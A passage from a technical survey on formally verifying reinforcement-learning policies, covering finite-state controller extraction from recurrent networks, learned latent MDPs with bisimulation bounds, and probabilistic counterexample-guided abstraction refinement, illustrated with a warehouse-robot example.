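node 1, inside aisle:   wait, stay in node 1
anything else:          go on, keep the node
```

To check this controller, one pairs every state s of the POMDP with every node n. The pairs form a Markov chain with the transition probabilities

P(⟨s,n⟩, ⟨s′,n′⟩) = η(n′|n,z) · Σ α(a|n,z) · δ(s,a)(s′), summed over all actions a

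where z is the observation in state s. This is the product chain, and it has at most |S| · |N| states. With the two lamps added, the warehouse has seven states, so there are 14 pairs. The robot can reach seven of them, none of which is a crash, so the crash probability is 0. A controller with a single node has to act the same way in both aisles. It can always drive on, which brings back the crash probability of 0.05, or always wait, which is safe but pointless in nine runs out of ten.

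In other tasks, a controller without memory can only perform poorly. Carr and colleagues give a POMDP with five states, three of which look alike, in which the agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches it with probability 1/3, but a two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

### Rounding the memory

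Koul and colleagues get finitely many nodes by rounding the hidden state. They train a second network, a quantised bottleneck network, which encodes h as a list of units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstructs h from this code. The whole procedure has six steps:

```
1. run the trained policy and record its hidden states and observation features
2. train one bottleneck network on the hidden states and one on the features
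3. insert both into the policy, so that all memory and input pass through the codes
4. if the score drops, retrain the result to match the original action probabilities
5. run the modified policy and record each code, input code, next code and action
6. merge equivalent nodes
```

Rounding makes training difficult because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. They also give the units the activation function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so values near zero stay near zero and the units use the code 0.

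With 64 units there are 3⁶⁴ possible codes, but only codes that occur in recorded runs become nodes. The video game Pong produced about 380 nodes, which merging reduced to three or four without any loss of score. The three-node machine has one node for each action, and the next node depends only on the latest observation, so the Pong network doesn't need its memory. The machine for Bowling plays a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what is on the screen.

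Koul and colleagues also tested the method on small tasks for which the correct machine is known. They recovered it in 11 of 12 configurations of a counting task, and in nearly all cases for seven standard formal languages. On the harder games, the rounding lost information. In Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the original network scored 773, while the rounded versions scored between 377 and 423 even after retraining. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press a button to continue, and the rounded policy never pressed it. This situation is rare in the recorded runs, so reconstructing it badly added almost nothing to the bottleneck networks' training loss. This failure is worrying for safety because accidents are also rare in recorded runs.

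The extracted machine also depends on settings unrelated to the policy. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, varied the number of units in the bottlenecks. For Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself up, four units gave a machine with 12 nodes and eight units gave one with 42. Merging reduced both to three. For a simulated moon landing, merging left 41 nodes under one setting and 19 under another, and the scores fell from 180 to 165 and from 205 to 147, respectively. If the merged machines had been exactly equivalent to the originals, the scores would have stayed the same. They probably fell because the recorded runs left many entries of the table blank, and merging filled them in.

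Danesh and colleagues also found that policies with equal scores can differ greatly in behaviour. In all seven Atari games they studied, removing every branch that depended on the screen did not lower the score. The games were deterministic, so a fixed list of moves was enough. In a random environment, a fixed list would behave very differently from a policy that reacts to the ball.

### Extracted controllers in a model checker

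Carr and colleagues connected this method to probabilistic model checking. Their POMDPs have finitely many observations, so they need a bottleneck network only for the memory. They build the memory table from simulated runs and get the action probabilities by querying the network for each node and observation. PRISM or Storm then checks the product chain. If the check fails, they either give the controller more memory or retrain the network.

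Most of the tasks take place on square grids, where a robot sees only its immediate surroundings. In the navigation task, it has to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. In the slippery task, it has to keep travelling between two places, although it sometimes slips sideways. The results are compared with those of PRISM-POMDP, a tool that searches for the best policy of any kind.

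| Task | States | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3×3 | 333 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Navigation, 4×4 | 1,088 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Slippery, 4×4 | 460 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Slippery, 5×5 | 730 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Navigation, 5×5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 |
| Navigation, 30×30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97 |

Each number is a probability of success. The largest case took about 17 hours, and a 40×40 grid exceeded the time limit. Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of the optimum, but that isn't true of every row. On the small slippery grid, the controller fails twice as often as the best policy. They don't report success rates for the networks themselves, so the shortfall could come from training as well as from extraction.

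On the 5×5 navigation task, training took two thirds of the total time, extraction about a quarter, and checking the chain 0.7%. More memory generally helped until the bottleneck had six to eight units, and made little difference after that. In a task where a rover has to inspect rocks and drill the valuable ones, the best one-node controller drilled nothing and drove straight to the exit.

### Learning an automaton from queries

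Rounding requires access to the network's internals and a choice of code size before extraction begins. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) instead adapts L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of queries. A membership query is the question of whether the network accepts a given string, and running the network answers it. An equivalence query is the question of whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings. If it does not, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

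One example is a network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so these two strings must lead to different states. It also accepts "0" and "11", and no continuation tried so far distinguishes them from the empty string, so L* assigns all three strings to the same state. L* now proposes a two-state automaton, which is correct.

The equivalence query is the difficult one because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a second one, built by dividing the network's hidden space into regions. When the two disagree on a string, the method runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample; otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one. The search ends when the two automata agree, but Weiss and colleagues note that this doesn't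 prove that either one matches the network.

They tested this on networks trained on random languages that need ten states. With a 30-second time limit, the extracted automata mostly had 10 or 11 states and agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which splits each dimension of the hidden space in two, didn't finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

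The search can also expose errors that ordinary testing misses. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise balanced parentheses, and it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Their method found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, whereas testing random strings for 400 seconds did not. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 2,000 test strings but accepted the invalid address "25.net". Extraction from that network ran out of time. The last complete automaton it proposed had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing, probably because no small automaton describes what the network had learned.

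These networks only accept or reject strings. A policy has to choose among several actions, and Koul and colleagues point out that such methods would first need to be extended to machines that output actions. Many policies also choose at random, so a single query isn't enough to determine what they do.

### Controllers of three or four nodes

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes Lexpop, a system that handles random policies. Lexpop trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, records about a million steps of the network's behaviour, and extracts a controller in one of two ways, both of which use only the recorded observations and actions.

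Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, arranges all recorded runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch and each node represents a history. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what the network did after them. Suppose the robot waited in 48 of 100 cases after one history and in 55 of 100 after another. The χ² statistic, which measures how surprising such a difference would be if both probabilities were equal, is 0.98. This is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the nodes can merge if their later branches match as well. With 30 and 55 cases, the statistic would be 12.8, and the nodes would stay separate.

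If some finite controller underlies the network's behaviour, Alergia finds it in the limit of infinite data. With limited data, the test tends to merge rare histories into common ones, a bias that matters for safety. For example, if the robot waited in 0 of 5 cases after one history and in 2 of 5 after another, the statistic is only 2.5, so the nodes merge even if the true probabilities are very different.

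The other way is to train a new network that has discrete memory from the start. Its memory is a choice among |N| nodes, where the user sets |N|. At each step, the network computes a score for every node and adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The node with the highest total becomes the next one, which draws each node with exactly the probability that the softmax function assigns to it. Picking the highest total has no useful gradient, so during training the network uses a blend of nodes instead:

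y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

Here p holds the scores, g holds the noise, and τ is a temperature that falls during training. If the totals for two nodes are 1.0 and 0.4, the blend is 65% to 35% at τ = 1 and 99.8% to 0.2% at τ = 0.1, which almost selects a single node. After training, Lexpop feeds every combination of node and observation through the new network and records the resulting probabilities in the tables α and η.

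Hudák and colleagues simulated the original networks and used Storm to compute the controllers' exact values. Each entry below is the mean of the middle half of ten training runs, with the average number of nodes in brackets. The last column gives results for Saynt, a leading solver that searches for controllers without a neural network.

| Model | States | Network, simulated | Alergia | Gumbel-softmax | Saynt |
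|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) | −36.91 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) | 0.40 |

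The values are probabilities of reaching a target for the last three models and rewards for the others, so higher is always better. On the evasion model, controllers with three or four nodes do practically as well as the network. On rocks-16, both kinds of controller score below Saynt, mostly because the network itself does. Extraction accounts for only 0.5 of the gap when done with the Gumbel-softmax method and 3.3 when done with Alergia.

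A controller with three nodes can still be large. The evasion model has about 158,000 different observations, and the controller has an entry for each observation in each node, or up to 474,000 entries. A model checker can handle such a table easily, but it is too large for a person to read. The data contain about a million recorded steps, so many of these observations must be rare or missing, and the Gumbel-softmax network fills in their entries by generalising.

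The intercept-16 row is more interesting to a safety engineer than the near-tie on the evasion model. The network's simulated success rate rounds to 1.00, while the controllers' exact success rates are 0.98 and 0.99. The difference is small, but it means the controllers fail 2% and 1% of the time, while the network's simulated failure rate is close to zero.

Extraction loses more performance when one controller has to work in a whole family of POMDPs, which share their states and observations but differ in their transition probabilities or rewards. Hudák and colleagues score the controller by its worst result in the family. In a family of 7,056 obstacle-avoidance models, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When they retrained the imitating network with continuous memory instead of discrete nodes, it matched the original network, so the gap came from the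 limited memory and not from poor imitation.

### Which policy the verdict is about

In all of these methods, the model checker analyzes the product of the environment and the extracted controller, without using the original network. Carr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not directly carry over to the network. A "safe" verdict therefore applies directly to the deployed system only if engineers install the extracted controller instead of the network.

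If the extracted controller runs in place of the network, the verdict is sound for the given POMDP, even if the controller imitates it poorly. The model checker computes the crash probability of the controller itself, including the effects of any extraction mistakes. If a controller failed to press a necessary button, as in Breakout, the check would show that it never reaches its goal. Nobody has to trust the network, because it is only a means of finding a good controller.

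This requires the installed software to behave exactly like the checked tables. If a controller chooses at random, its random number generator must produce the right probabilities. Koul and colleagues and Carr and colleagues build their memory tables from recorded runs, so the tables may have blank entries for combinations of node and observation that never occurred. In these cases, the software must do what the model assumes. Lexpop's Gumbel-softmax controllers avoid this problem because their tables cover every combination.

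Installing the controller means accepting the performance lost in extraction, which is almost none on the evasion model and almost half the score in Breakout. When the observations are camera images, the controller needs another network besides its tables, to turn each image into one of finitely many symbols. The POMDP then needs the probability of each symbol in each state.

If the engineers install the network instead of the extracted controller, they need a further argument that the verdict also holds for the network. Suppose the warehouse robot's network stores the red lamp as a number h, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% with every step, and the robot waits as long as h is above 0.5. After six steps h is 0.53, but after seven it is 0.48, and the robot drives into the cluttered aisle. If someone cleared the way within six steps in all recorded runs, extraction gives the two-node controller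 from above, which waits as long as necessary and has a crash probability of 0. If clearing takes longer in 2% of cases, the network's crash probability is 0.1 · 0.02 · 0.5 = 0.001. The verdict "never crashes" is then false for the network, even though the network and the controller agree on every recorded decision.

High fidelity is therefore evidence about the network but not proof. Equal scores are even weaker evidence, because two policies can earn the same score with different decisions, as the Atari games showed. Lexpop compares the network and its controllers by score, and with limited precision. With about 2,000 simulated runs and a success rate of 0.85, the statistical error of a single estimate is around 0.016, which is more than the difference between the network and its controllers on the evasion model.

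### Kolen's objection

A more basic doubt is whether a recurrent network contains a finite machine at all. Kolen raised this doubt in *Fool's Gold* in the 1990s, when researchers had begun to extract automata by grouping nearby hidden states. He gave two reasons why the extracted machine could be an illusion.

One problem is that nearby hidden states need not have similar futures. Kolen built a network with three memory units and an output that is either A or B. He started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step, and after 50 steps the states had spread over the whole region in which the network operates. However finely the hidden states are grouped, some group will contain states that later behave differently. The extracted machine then appears to act at random, although the network is deterministic.

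The other reason is that the observer chooses the groups. Kolen's example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer who records at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left (l) or right (r) gets runs of r followed by equally long runs of l, give or take one. The sequences from all rotation speeds together form a context-free language, a type that also includes balanced parentheses and in general takes unlimited memory to recognize. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, the language is of a still more complex type. The complexity comes from how the wheel is observed, since the wheel itself is equally simple in both cases.

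Kolen himself limited the objection, writing that a network's actual dynamics may not matter if engineers use it only to obtain a finite machine and then discard the network. The objection therefore does not apply when the finite controller itself runs on the robot.

There are partial solutions for networks that stay in use. Some researchers make the memory discrete during training. Das and Mozer, for example, designed a network that learns to pull its hidden state back to one of a finite set of points, treating any deviation as noise. The two bottlenecks of Koul and colleagues serve a similar purpose in an already trained network, though the result is strictly a new network. There is also evidence that ordinary training often produces finite behaviour on its own. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often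 classified all test strings of up to 1,000 symbols correctly, and the analysis found that they emulate finite automata.

Weiss and colleagues have the best answer to the point about the observer. Instead of fixing the groups in advance, their method splits a region only when it finds two specific inputs that the network treats differently. Every state of the final automaton is also based on concrete inputs, so an unlucky division of the hidden space can't add complexity that the network lacks.

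An extracted automaton can leave out complexity that the network has. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process. Balanced parentheses are one such language. The automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted for it were correct only up to a nesting depth of eight, although the training strings went up to eleven.

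Sensitivity to small differences is still a problem for proving anything about the network itself. A sound model would have to keep every possible successor of a group of hidden states, as the box methods do for physical states. For Kolen's group of 1,000 points, the model would have to allow both outputs at the seventh step. The points still all had the same output at the tenth step, but by the fiftieth they were so spread out that the model could rule out almost nothing.

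## Can the environment be learned along with the controller?

Checking an extracted controller still requires the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown for many systems. An engineer may have only a simulator or the robot itself, and can observe the outcome of each action but not its probability. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, learn a finite model from such runs. Their main tool is an autoencoder, the kind of network that Koul and colleagues used to turn a policy's memory into short codes. Here it encodes the environment's states, and the codes become the states of the finite model. Training also produces the transition probabilities between codes, along with a new policy that chooses actions based on the codes.

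### The latent model

The finite model, called a latent MDP, comes with functions that connect it to the real system:

```
φ    encoder: turns a real state s into a code φ(s)
P̄    probability of each next code, given the current code and action
R̄    reward for each code and action
π̄    distilled policy: picks an action from the code
ψ    turns that action into a real one, such as a motor torque
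```

In the real environment, the robot runs φ, π̄ and ψ in turn at every step. In the model, π̄ acts only on codes, so a model checker can compute its crash probability without the environment.

Each code is a string of bits, so nine bits give 512 states and sixteen give 65,536. Some of the bits hold labels such as "unsafe", which come from a function that someone has to supply. Because these labels are part of the code, no code can stand for both a safe and an unsafe state. But the encoder can still merge two safe states that carry very different risks.

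### Bisimulation distance

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and reward, and if every action leads from both of them to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Learned probabilities almost never match exactly, so Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use a distance that measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. For a fixed policy, and leaving rewards aside, it is

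d(s,t) = 1 if the labels of s and t differ, and otherwise d(s,t) = γ · W(P(s), P(t))

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where each unit of probability moved from state u to state v adds d(u,v) to the total. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to differences that appear later. The definition of d refers to d itself, but only one function satisfies it.

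In the aisle example, the distance between goal and crash is 1 because their labels differ. The clear aisle always leads to the goal and the cluttered one only half the time, so matching them means moving a probability of 0.5 from goal to crash. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the aisles is 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. This is also the difference between their discounted crash probabilities, where a crash after k steps is weighted by γᵏ. In general, the discounted probabilities of reaching a label from two states differ by at most the distance between the states.

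The same distance can be measured between a real state and its code. If it is small, the model's discounted crash probability is close to the real one.

### From one-step errors to a bound

Nobody can compute this distance directly for an unknown environment with continuous states. What one can measure is how wrong the model is about a single step. There are two such errors, called local losses:

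L_R = average of |R(s,a) − R̄(φ(s),a)|
L_P = average of TV(φP(s,a), P̄(φ(s),a))

Here φP(s,a) is the real distribution over next codes. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. They limit the average distance between a state and its code:

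average of d(s,φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ)

The part about labels has a short proof. A state and its code share a label, so the distance between them is γ times the average distance between their next states under the best matching. One can match these in two steps. Replacing each real next state by its code adds the distance between the two. Correcting the model's probabilities then adds at most L_P on average, because no distance exceeds 1. In the long run, the average distance A between a state and its code is the same for next states as for current ones, so A ≤ γ(A + L_P), which gives A ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

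Suppose the transition loss is 0.01, so the model misplaces one percent of the probability at each step, and ignore the reward loss. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.09. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.99, which is almost uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. Getting the bound back to 0.09 at γ = 0.99 would require a loss below 0.001. But γ = 0.9 is a poor choice for safety, because it gives a crash after 50 steps only half a percent of the weight of a crash now.

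### Rare states

An average of 0.09 also leaves room for a model that is perfect in 91% of visits and completely wrong in the rest. For a single state, one has to divide by ξ(s), the share of time the policy spends there. If s and t have the same code,

d(s,t) ≤ (L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t))

Suppose the encoder merges the two aisles, and the model learns a crash probability of 0.05 for the merged state. Each run takes three steps, including the return to the start, so the robot spends 30% of its time in the clear aisle and 3.3% in the cluttered one. The model's probabilities are off by 0.05 in the clear aisle and by 0.45 in the cluttered one, which gives a transition loss of 0.03. At γ = 0.9 the average bound is 0.27. The bound on the distance between the aisles multiplies this by the sum of the reciprocals of the two time shares, which gives 0.27 · (3.3 + 30) = 9, while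 the true distance is 0.45.

The guarantee is therefore weakest in states close to an accident, which matter most for safety, because a well-trained policy seldom visits them. In continuous spaces the guarantee can disappear, because a single state usually has a visiting frequency of zero, which makes the bound undefined (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025, *Deep SPI*). *Deep SPI* proves a replacement bound that holds with high probability over the visited states, but rare states can still be among the exceptions.

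### Estimating the losses

To estimate the transition loss, one runs the distilled policy for T steps and averages the probability that the model gave to anything other than what happened:

L̂_P = (1/T) · Σ [1 − P̄(φ(sₜ₊₁) | φ(sₜ), aₜ)]

This gives a PAC guarantee. With T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) steps, the estimate is within ε of its expected value with confidence 1 − δ. Keeping the error within 0.01 at 99.5% confidence takes about 33,400 steps, regardless of network size. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires independent samples. Consecutive steps of a run are correlated, so in practice one may need more steps.

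The expected value of the estimate is an upper bound on the true loss and can be far too high. If a coin decides the next state and the model has the probabilities exactly right, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Even the correct five-state model of the warehouse gets an estimated loss of 0.077, because nobody can predict which aisle the robot will enter. The bound computed from this estimate is 0.69 at γ = 0.9 and 7.6 at γ = 0.99. The error is on the cautious side, but it makes an accurate model of a random environment look like a bad one. Avoiding it would take a simulator that can return to the same state many times to sample what follows.

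### Two ways of training the model

The 2021 method trains a variational autoencoder on recorded runs of an already trained policy. Training minimises the sum of the distortion, which is high if the decoder reconstructs states, actions and rewards badly from the codes, and the rate, which is high if the latent MDP predicts the next code badly.

An encoder that gives every state the same code makes the next code perfectly predictable. Training can get stuck in this useless solution, a problem known as posterior collapse. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, ordinary sampling of the training data left only two codes in use. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the use of many codes, phasing in the rate term and replaying rare codes more often. The rate term is only a stand-in for the transition loss, so the guarantee depends on measuring that loss after training.

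Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, put the losses themselves into the training objective:

reconstruction error + L_R + β · (steady-state term + L_P)

The steady-state term compares the codes and actions that the original policy produces in the real environment with those that the distilled policy produces in the model. Minimising it makes the distilled policy imitate the original. Two extra networks estimate this term and the transition loss as Wasserstein distances, and β sets the weight of these two terms.

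The new method also predicts the bits of the next code one at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, whereas the old method treated them as independent. In the cluttered aisle, where the "goal" and "crash" bits each have probability 0.5, independent bits would give a 25% chance of reaching the goal and crashing at once, and a 25% chance of neither. With the new method, posterior collapse no longer occurred, and distillation was up to ten times faster.

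### What the measured losses guarantee

The 2023 experiments cover five standard control tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Failure means entering an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and the moon landing, not reaching the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in the pendulum task. The bound in the table is γ · L_P / (1 − γ), computed from the measured transition losses.

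| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound at γ = 0.99 | Discounted failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| Moon landing | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Every bound is far above 1, so none of these failure probabilities has a meaningful guarantee. The 2021 method had similar losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. For the moon landing, the bound drops below 1 only if γ is below about 0.88, and a crash after 20 steps then counts for less than a tenth as much as an immediate one.

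The models may still be much more accurate than their bounds guarantee. Delgrange and colleagues compared the discounted reward that each model predicts with the average from simulation. The difference was 0.04 for the moon landing and 4.3 for the pendulum, where the possible range is −50 to 50 if rewards are scaled as the theory requires. This is encouraging for typical behaviour, but the comparison could miss rare failures because they barely change an average reward.

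Discounting also makes failure probabilities look lower than they are. At γ = 0.99, a failure after 200 steps is weighted by 0.13. If all CartPole failures came that late, the 0.032 in the table would mean that 24% of runs fail. Moving γ closer to 1 fixes this but makes the bound grow without limit.

The theory also assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that the system keeps returning to all parts of its state space. Training in episodes satisfies this assumption because each run ends and the next one begins at the start. But over endless restarts, every possible crash eventually happens, so it is more useful to ask whether the robot crashes before the next restart.

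### The distilled policy

Both losses are averages over the distilled policy's runs, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the original network. As with finite-state controllers, engineers have to install the distilled policy to benefit from the guarantee, but this policy still contains a neural network, the encoder, which the model checker never examines. The encoder's errors appear only in the measured losses.

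In these tasks, the distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals, and some earned more. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that the original networks sometimes choose different actions in states that behave almost identically, and that merging these states removes this weakness. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were laborious to distil.

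In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) train the encoder, the latent MDP and the policy together from the start, so they don't need an original policy. Their agent crosses a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries. It learns one policy for each exit direction, and a planner uses the latent models to choose the exit from each room.

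The measured transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78. For nine rooms and an agent with three lives, the model predicted a discounted success probability of 0.43, whereas simulation gave 0.01. For 49 rooms, the model predicted 0.004 and simulation gave 0.000006. The prediction was too high in all five settings, although Delgrange and colleagues describe it as close to the observed values. The model may have underestimated the time to success more than the risk of failure. In the nine-room case, 70% of the simulated runs succeeded. If all successful runs took equally long, the predicted value would imply about 48 steps per run and the simulated value about 420.

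### When the policy changes

A loss measured under one policy can be useless for another. In the grid of rooms, the planner changes where the agent enters each room, and in the worst case the losses from training in separate rooms are unrelated to the loss in the whole building. The guarantee carries over to the whole building only if the starting situations used in training cover those in which the agent will enter each room under the planner.

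*Deep SPI* addresses the same problem during training. In one of its examples, an agent almost never takes an action that leads to a bad region, so the model's errors there hardly affect the losses. The model can then wrongly predict a large reward in that region, and a policy optimised in the model learns to go there.

The remedy is to change the policy in small steps. Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between real and predicted reward that holds as long as no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as before. At γ = 0.99, an action with probability 0.5 can rise to at most 0.505. The practical algorithm discourages larger changes but doesn't forbid them. It outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, across 57 Atari games. A variant that improved the policy only on runs simulated in the model had a median score below PPO's. "Safe" here means that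 the expected reward does not drop by much, so a new policy can count as safe even if it crashes as often as the old one.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that trained in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot's world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat such routes as uncertified and update its error estimates as new data arrive. The paper is a research agenda and has no experiments yet.

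### Models learned from images and sensors

Other recent work keeps the learned states continuous. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) learns a compact state from camera images, the dynamics of that state, and a score for how safe each state is. The controller then plans with a margin for prediction errors. Because the score is also learned, it can rate an unsafe state as safe. The latent MDP's reserved label bits rule out this error. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes a similar method in which a classifier recognises failures and an algorithm computes the states from which failure is unavoidable. The algorithm uses the predicted dynamics, so its result holds for the real robot only if the predictions are accurate. The survey also cites conditions under which a safety proof in the learned space also holds for the real system, mainly that the learned dynamics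 approximately match the true ones.

The method in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* uses worst-case errors instead of average ones. It divides a learned two-dimensional space into cells and restricts the encoder's structure so that sampled points are enough to enclose the image of each unsafe region. A statistical model predicts where each cell leads, with an error margin, and the abstraction keeps a transition to every cell that overlaps the prediction or its margin. This is the same cautious approach used for the merged aisle, but here the dynamics are learned. The method uses the encoder only for the analysis, so the verdict applies to the original network.

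The largest test used a robot with 24 distance readings and a two-dimensional position, steered by a trained network. In just under two hours, the method proved with at least 99.99% confidence that the robot reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle when it starts in about 48% of the learned space. The rest includes cells near an obstacle from which some real runs succeed and others crash. The error margin depends on assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are and on having enough data to learn them well. The method also requires a system without noise, so it can't yet give a crash probability.

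## When is a probabilistic counterexample spurious, and how is the abstraction refined?

A conservative abstraction can raise false alarms. The merged warehouse model raises one because its worst-case crash probability is 0.5, above the bound of 0.1. After a failed check, an engineer has to find out whether the violation is real and, if it isn't, which abstract states to split. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates both steps.

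### Systems without probabilities

Clarke and colleagues proposed CEGAR in 2000 for systems without probabilities, in which a violation is a single path from a starting state to an unsafe one. The procedure is a loop:

```
1. build the abstract model from the current predicates
2. search it for a path from a starting state to an unsafe state
3. if there is no such path, report "safe"
4. check whether the real system can follow the path
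5. if it can, report "unsafe"
6. if it can't, add predicates that rule the path out, and return to step 1
```

For step 4, a solver looks for concrete values that fit the whole path. One way to set up this query is to work backwards with weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of an action is what must be true before it so that a given condition holds afterwards. Suppose the warehouse robot's battery charge b drops by 1 with every move, and its brakes fail at a junction if b ≤ 2. The abstract model doesn't record b, so it contains a path on which the robot reaches the junction in two moves and crashes. For b ≤ 2 to hold at the junction, b ≤ 3 must hold one move earlier and b ≤ 4 at the start. If the robot always starts with a charge of at least 8, the path is spurious.

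The same calculation provides the new predicates. Adding b ≤ 2, b ≤ 3 and b ≤ 4 lets the abstract model track the relevant part of the charge along the path. The crash then disappears, although the model still doesn't distinguish a charge of 8 from one of 80.

### Why one path is not enough

If the probability of a crash must be at most 0.1, a single crashing path with probability 0.05 doesn't show a violation. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) therefore defines a counterexample for a Markov chain as a set of unsafe paths whose total probability violates the bound. A finite set is always enough when the bound is "at most p". If the crash probability exceeds p, adding paths one at a time brings the total as close to the crash probability as desired, so it passes p after finitely many paths. A finite set may not be enough when the bound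 is "less than p". If the crash probability is exactly p and the system can go around a loop any number of times before crashing, every finite set of paths can total less than p.

The most informative paths are the most probable ones, and finding them is a shortest-path problem. Han and colleagues give each transition the length −log P(s,s′), so that adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities. In the aisle example, with natural logarithms, the step into the cluttered aisle has length 2.303 and the crash has length 0.693. Their sum, 2.996, corresponds to a probability of 0.05. Standard algorithms can list paths in order of length, starting with the shortest, until their total probability exceeds the bound. The resulting counterexample has the fewest paths possible, and the highest total probability of any counterexample with that many paths. Model checkers don't produce such a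 set when they compute the probability, so finding one takes dedicated algorithms, as Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues note in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (2014).

An abstract model also has nondeterministic choices, and two paths may need different choices in the same state. In *Probabilistic CEGAR*, Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang define a counterexample as a starting state together with an adversary under which the crash probability exceeds the bound. Fixing both leaves a Markov chain, which usually contains loops that the solvers used for ordinary CEGAR can't handle directly. They avoid this problem by taking a finite set of paths from the chain, as Han and Katoen had proposed.

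Path sets are sufficient counterexamples for bounds on reaching an unsafe state, but not for all safety properties that PCTL can express. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, show that some violations have no counterexample that is a path set, a tree or even a Markov chain, so they use small MDPs instead. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

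### Splitting the merged aisle

The worst-case crash in the merged warehouse model looks like one path through "aisle", but it combines two different random outcomes. To keep them apart, Hermanns and colleagues label each transition with the outcome that caused it:

```
start, outcome "clear" (0.9)      -> aisle -> crash (0.5)    total 0.45
start, outcome "cluttered" (0.1)  -> aisle -> crash (0.5)    total 0.05
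```

The check starts with the first path because it is more probable. This path is spurious because a crash requires the robot to be in the cluttered aisle, but the outcome "clear" puts it in the other one. Removing the path reduces the total probability from 0.5 to 0.05.

The contradiction also shows that the abstraction is missing whether the aisle is cluttered. Adding this as a predicate splits the merged state in two and restores the original five-state chain. Its crash probability of 0.05 is below the bound, so the robot is safe. With a bound of 0.01, the same split would leave one real path to a crash with probability 0.05, so the verdict would be "unsafe".

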